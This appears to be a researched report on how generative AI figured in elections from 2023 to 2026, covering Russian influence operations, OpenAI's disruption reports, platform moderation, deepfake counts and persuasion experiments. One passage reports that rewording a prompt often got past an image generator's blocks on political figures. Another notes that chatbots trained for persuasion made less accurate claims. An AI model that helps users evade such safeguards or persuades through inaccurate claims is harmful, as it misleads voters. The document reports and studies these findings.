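Some users of X called the video a deepfake because the man's mouth looked distorted. Hany Farid, the forensics expert who had commented on the fake Fauci pictures, blamed the distortions on video compression, and his team found no evidence of generative AI. Tests by students of Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, also suggested that the video was not a deepfake. Oren Etzioni, who founded a deepfake-detection non-profit, thought the footage was probably real but found signs that someone had altered the sound. In Williams's *Deepfake or cheapfake?* (2024), Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI in Wellington, thought the video was probably a deepfake because the teeth seemed to merge and the eyebrows moved at odd moments, though he conceded that its low resolution made it hard to be sure.

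The man was more likely an impersonator than a deepfake. People usually make deepfakes to copy a particular person, and he did not look or sound like Metro. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), the intelligence agencies blamed Russia and cited "several indicators of manipulation", without specifying AI.

If the operators hired an actor and relied on sympathetic accounts to spread the clip, OpenAI would have had nothing to detect. The low ratings of the campaigns it caught are therefore a poor guide to the overall reach of Russian propaganda that year. Wide reach does not necessarily change votes, however, and Linvill thought Russia had played "only a marginal role" in the result.

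Storm-1516 has since come to depend more on AI, if the available accounts are right. Ukrainian intelligence says a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the group's servers and AI tools, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). In early 2026, the group produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year before. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicise such claims, but a leak offers some support. In November 2026, hackers released files from the computers of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who works on the campaign. The files include a simulation of a program he developed to spread disinformation articles in bulk with AI, according to Bernhard's *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (2026). Bernhard's news organisation, Correctiv, checked samples of the files, though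 its source said the files were incomplete.

### OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI continued to publish its findings, which changed little for some time. In *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024), the company said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. Four had produced some material about elections, but only one, in Rwanda, had focused on them. All four were in Category 2. The deception in the report that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

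One of the four, an Iranian operation called Storm-2035, wrote about the American election among other subjects. Microsoft had published a list of the operation's websites in August 2024. OpenAI used the list to find related ChatGPT accounts and learned that the same people were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then connected the Instagram account with a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted users in Scotland.

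By mid-2025, OpenAI was reporting somewhat higher engagement. Its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a Chinese operation whose two TikTok videos together gathered 25,000 likes. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3, which requires some engagement on several platforms, but only if the likes were real. It had good reason to doubt them, because the operators had generated 220 comments for one of the videos, and TikTok displayed 199. Another operation, apparently from Russia, supported the far-right AfD party around the 2025 German election. It had 1,755 subscribers on Telegram and more than 27,000 followers on X, and OpenAI placed it near the top of Category 2.

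In October 2025, OpenAI said it had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hackers and scammers. Most were adding AI to their existing routines, and a growing number were using several companies' models, according to its October update to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A returning Russian operation called Stop News used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video generators. Its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers, according to OpenAI's separate account of the case, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The use of several companies' models is more worrying than the account's reach, because each company sees less of the operation.

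On 25 August 2026, OpenAI exposed a more elaborate Russian effort. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and said its members included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It published a "sovereignty index" in which it flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles the company checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

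AI had a supporting role in the operation. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian, but OpenAI's models did not produce the institute's articles or index. The summary of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* is therefore misleading in describing the operation as using ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index. The article, by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, is more careful. Brandt reported that the institute had listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it.

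Most of the posts had few views, but the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3. It found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, and its website was still online in early September.

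### Whether platforms are the greater danger

State officials told Bergengruen in April 2024 that they doubted social media platforms would act against deceptive AI content. Two months earlier, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) had argued in *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, written for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the distribution of false, hateful and violent content on social media, not the creation of content with AI. They also argued that the platforms were dismantling defences they had strengthened after Russia's interference in 2016.

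X was the NYU researchers' main example. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and had dismissed 6,000 people, 80% of its staff, by the following spring. In September 2023, he said of its election integrity team, "Yeah, they're gone." Meta had more than 300 people working on elections in 2020 and about 60 by the 2022 midterms. In an essay for TIME, the researchers added that YouTube had dropped a policy under which it had removed tens of thousands of videos that falsely called the 2020 election illegitimate.

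The essay gave Meta credit for still funding more than 90 outside fact-checking organisations. But in January 2025, Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X does.

The companies defended most of these changes as support for free speech. A senior executive at X told Barrett and colleagues that the company did not want to decide what was election misinformation. X relies on Community Notes, which lets users add comments to posts that may mislead, and says its own research shows that people who see a note are less likely to share the post. Critics say that X displays only a small share of the notes and that partisans can manipulate the system. Meta said that many employees outside its elections team still worked on elections.

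Barrett and colleagues wanted platforms to label or remove claims that the 2020 election was rigged, which they expected Trump to use to undermine trust in the 2024 vote. A better objection than the companies' own is that such a rule may be accurate and still fall almost entirely on one party, with a private company as the judge. AI and distribution also aren't really separate problems, since cheaper fakes give the platforms more to moderate. The NYU researchers acknowledged this in their essay, writing that social media made the threat from AI more daunting.

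The events of that autumn mostly support Barrett and colleagues' argument. The five operations OpenAI disclosed used AI but found no audience, while millions of people saw the Walz video, which was apparently made without AI. X added labels to the video, though copies stayed online, and it suspended several accounts that had shared Storm-1516's videos, but not until election day. It is less clear that the staff cuts were to blame. Even a larger team would have had less than a day to identify the Walz video as false before millions had seen it, and The Washington Post had to find the real Metro in Hawaii to confirm that it was false.

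### How image generators treated the candidates

Makers of image generators also moderate content by refusing or altering users' requests. OpenAI had cited this as a defence in its May report. Its image model was supposed to decline requests for public figures by name, and it had refused to draw European politicians for Doppelganger. Princeton researchers Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested such safeguards in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They took 200 headlines about eight politicians, including Trump, Harris and their running mates, from both reliable and unreliable news sites. A language model turned each headline into a request for a photograph and then reworded it, producing 400 prompts. From 4 August to 30 November, the researchers sent the same prompts every week to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI and StarryAI,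 for a total of 7,200 requests to each.

OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares overall but had very different policies. OpenAI blocked a fairly steady share each week and rewrote the rest, changing a request for Tim Walz, for example, to one for "a Caucasian male politician". Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a political figure's name. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64%, and to 96% for people on the presidential tickets. It loosened its blocking again two weeks after the vote. The researchers found no clear change in Stability AI's published policy that would explain these shifts.

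The blocking was also inconsistent. Only three prompts failed in every week of the study, including one that asked OpenAI to show Harris "staging a coup" against Biden. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time, so users could often get around a block by rewording the prompt. Stability AI treated the two versions alike in 96% of cases, largely because it allowed nearly everything for most of the study.

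These rates do not measure how well the companies prevented deception. Many of the prompts described ordinary events, such as Walz meeting a crowd, and blocking such images protects nobody. The researchers also used the companies' developer interfaces, where safeguards may differ from those in consumer apps, and they could not say how often people used such images in politics. OpenAI's rewriting seems the most sensible of the three approaches because it withholds the candidate's likeness without refusing the whole request. But anyone frustrated by it could use StarryAI instead, whose model was adapted from freely available software.

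## What later studies found about AI's effect on elections

Tests of image generators show what people could have made in 2024, but not what voters saw or believed. Other researchers have counted the fakes that became known, run experiments on volunteers and studied whether people still trust genuine recordings. None of the work described here shows that AI changed the result of an election that year, but most of these methods could easily miss a small effect.

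### Counting known fakes

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Many of these were ordinary campaigning. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters. The 39 also included chatbots that answered voters' questions wrongly, which can do harm even without intent.

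Four of the remaining cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan thought an impersonator could have recorded the New Hampshire robocall about as easily.

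They also found that cheap fakes were much more common than AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the American election, found them seven times as often. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

The cost estimates are the weakest part of the argument. They are Kapoor and Narayanan's own, and each covers a single fake. A few hundred dollars is little for a national party, but it adds up for someone who wants a hundred versions in ten languages. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they were judging their own forecast. Still, the comparison with cheap fakes does not depend on their cost estimates.

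The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, used a stricter standard and counted only fakes that had gone viral. Its researchers found 16 confirmed cases in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Europarabct. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) reported that the American election had far more, though the researchers still considered the volume moderate. In written evidence to the British Parliament, the Institute said it had found no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Its two main reasons were that there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

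In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on the company's platforms. The figure covers major elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil and several other places. It is less decisive than it sounds because it is a share of everything fact-checkers rated as misinformation, apparently on any subject. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and Meta exempted politicians from fact-checking. The company had an interest in showing that its defences had worked.

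All these counts have the same gaps. A fake enters a database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as AI and reports it, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. Researchers also cannot see most of what people forward in private messages. The German Marshall Fund's list of election deepfakes has 133 entries and WIRED's has 78, although the Fund's list starts in September 2023.

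A count of deceptions also leaves out AI that persuades openly. Michigan Public reported that Indonesia's Golkar party released a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Viewers presumably knew he was dead. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency after a campaign that used AI to portray him as a likeable cartoon. These images may have influenced more voters than many of the deceptive fakes.

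According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on distribution, because AI makes a fake cheaper to produce but does not make anyone notice it. If fear of the consequences restrains campaigns more than the difficulty of getting attention does, deception could increase quickly once they see others get away with it.

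### The Slovak recording

The best-known claim that a deepfake decided a national vote concerns Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, an audio clip began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. He appeared to describe buying votes in Roma villages, according to the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted the clip on his Telegram channel, which had more than 10,000 followers. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reported that it also spread by chain email and that tens of thousands of people heard it.

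Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied that the conversation had happened, but the clip was harder to rebut because it had appeared during the country's "silence period", when the media may not discuss election developments. Exit polls put Šimečka ahead, but he lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The Dial said in *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) that the fake had "swung" the election.

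De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt this. They point out that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them, which probably made his support look smaller than it was. The exit-poll argument also has a simpler problem, which is that exit polls question people who have just voted. The clip had been online for two days by then, so any votes it changed should have shown up in the exit polls too.

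The margin is another reason to doubt that the clip decided the election. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead of Šimečka's, a gap of nearly 150,000 votes. If tens of thousands of people heard the clip, it could not have accounted for that gap even if it changed all their votes, unless many more heard it privately.

De Nadal and Jančárik mainly argue that Fico had much deeper sources of support. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia for more than a decade, many Slovaks felt a historical affinity with Russia, and only 18% trusted their government before the election. More than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Such people were the most likely to believe the clip, but many probably had little intention of voting for Šimečka anyway.

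A fake could still affect an election by persuading people who already agree with it to vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip did this in Slovakia by galvanising disenchanted voters, but acknowledges that a lack of data made its analysis speculative. This effect is more plausible than the clip changing many voters' minds. To test it, researchers would need to know who heard the clip and which of them would otherwise have stayed home.

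De Nadal and Jančárik criticise researchers who dismiss the danger of deepfakes because most people see little misinformation online. The studies behind this view often cover countries where the media is more trusted than in Slovakia, and they miss much of what circulates on encrypted apps. Prominent politicians also shared the Slovak clip, which gave it an audience and some credibility that an anonymous account could not have provided.

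### Experiments on belief and persuasion

Experiments can establish cause and effect more reliably than case studies because researchers decide at random who sees what. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger showed invented political scandals to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Up to half believed the deepfake videos, but participants were about as likely to believe the same scandals when presented as text or audio, so the false story seems to have mattered more than the technology used to present it.

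Researchers at Utah Valley University compared deepfakes with genuine recordings instead. The fakes influenced opinion as effectively as the real media and scored as high or higher for credibility, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The two results are compatible, since a good deepfake can influence opinion as much as a real video even if a false headline may achieve much of the same effect with less effort.

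Chatbots may influence voters differently, because they can answer each person's objections. About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models shifted opposing voters by around 10 points.

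Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study of persuasion on political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain and 19 models. They found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

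These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but they are shifts on a scale of preference, not changes in vote share. Most Trump supporters who moved 3.9 points would still have preferred Trump.

The participants had also agreed to talk to a political chatbot for several minutes, and few voters would do that with a chatbot for a candidate they opposed. If one Trump supporter in fifty had such a conversation during the campaign, the average shift among Trump's supporters would be less than a tenth of a point, even if the full effect lasted until election day. In a real campaign, both sides would have chatbots, and voters would also hear from friends, candidates and journalists.

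Exposure could increase, however, if people choose to consult chatbots about politics. A company whose assistant leaned towards one candidate would already have an audience. The experiments also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they may understate what current models can do. Their results are stronger evidence of what AI could do in a future election than of what it did in 2024.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

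In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily described the liar's dividend as a greater danger than voters believing fakes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, added that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

An early experiment partly supports this worry. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

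The best direct test of the liar's dividend found more mixed results. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. This denial won back more support than apologising or staying silent when the report was in writing, but it largely failed when there was video. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

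The liar's dividend is real, but in these experiments it came mostly from denying written stories, an old tactic. It is uncertain whether video still offers the same protection against false denials, since people who have watched many lifelike fakes may find a denial easier to accept. Trump tried such a denial in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there, but it would be much harder to prove that a recording of a private conversation was real.

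De Nadal and Jančárik describe the opposite tactic, in which politicians pass off a deepfake as genuine and claim to have believed it. This may be the safer lie, because it is hard to prove that a politician knew a convincing recording was fake.

### Whether the alarm was overdone

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about AI and elections were exaggerated. Their first argument is that votes are hard to change because most people have stable loyalties, pay limited attention to politics and already encounter more campaign messages than they can absorb. Many more false posts would therefore compete for the same attention and mostly reach people who wanted to believe them.

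They also worry that the alarm distracts from larger threats to elections, such as politicians who lie, the intimidation of voters and officials, and attacks on journalists. In *Not the AI election*, for example, the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the American campaign's false claims about immigrants eating pets or about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Prominent politicians spread the pet story, and no safeguard on an image generator would have stopped them. Alarm can also give governments an excuse for bad laws. De Nadal and Jančárik note that several have criminalised "fake news", with penalties that include prison.

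The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that advocates for voting rights, accepts that AI did not disrupt the 2024 election. But in *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* (2025) it expects greater effects in future. The strongest argument for this view is that 2024 was an early test of a technology that was improving quickly. Many of the fakes were crude, and campaigns had little experience of using them. A fake could also do damage that national results would not show, for example in a close local race with no reporter to check a recording.

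Deepfakes can also do harm without changing an election's result. Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that they had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" and cementing misleading views of candidates. That fits the Turing Institute's finding that deepfakes mainly reached people who already agreed with them. Under Simon and Altay's argument, such an audience is a reason for calm because few votes change, but deepfakes that reach it can still make the parties' supporters more hostile to each other.

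The two assessments disagree more about what to expect next than about 2024. Simon and Altay explain that year better, because counts, case studies and experiments all point to limits on persuasion that have little to do with the quality of fakes. Better software does not remove those limits. But their argument about scarce attention is weaker where the people using AI already have the money and the audience to get a message seen, as American parties do.

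### The 2026 midterms

On 11 March 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) revealed a new advertisement by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm. In it, a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appears in front of a Texas flag and recites social media posts the real Talarico wrote years earlier. The committee had made deepfakes of Democrats before, but this was its first to show a fake candidate talking this realistically for this long (more than a minute), according to Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*.

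Talarico never made the video. The posts were real, so the committee could say it was only quoting him, but the fake Talarico also comments on them with approval. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he says "So true" after one about "radicalised white men". A viewer could not tell which words were his. An on-screen label read "AI-generated", but a label may not undo the impression. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people can keep negative feelings about a public figure even when they know an ad is synthetic.

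In *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, Tuquero (2026) reported that by June a conservative nonprofit had also released several AI-generated ads that distorted Talarico's words and positions.

The Wesleyan Media Project, an ad-tracking project that Franz and Ridout help direct, counted 33 AI ads across the country by May and at least 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Republican candidates and groups supporting them sponsored 80% of these, and 69% carried no AI disclaimer. The researchers found ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and stress that they must have missed some. Because disclaimers make ads easier to find, the true share without one may be higher.

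After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. This implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, which is so low that trackers may have missed some. The totals also include ads that used AI for harmless scenery or obvious cartoons, so not all the money was spent on deception.

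Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, called him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, in which Republicans lost heavily. His victory doesn't establish that the ads didn't sway voters, as the headline claims. He might have won by more without them, or the attention might have helped him, and a bad year for Republicans would hide a small effect in either direction. Inferring the effect of fakes from Šimečka's defeat has the same flaw, since neither result shows how people would have voted without them.

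The ads may even have hurt their sponsors. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more* argues that a synthetic ad can erode trust, making voters less willing to believe a more credible ad that later makes the same claim. A campaign could test this by showing an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional version in others, then comparing turnout and votes. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology and had much left to try.
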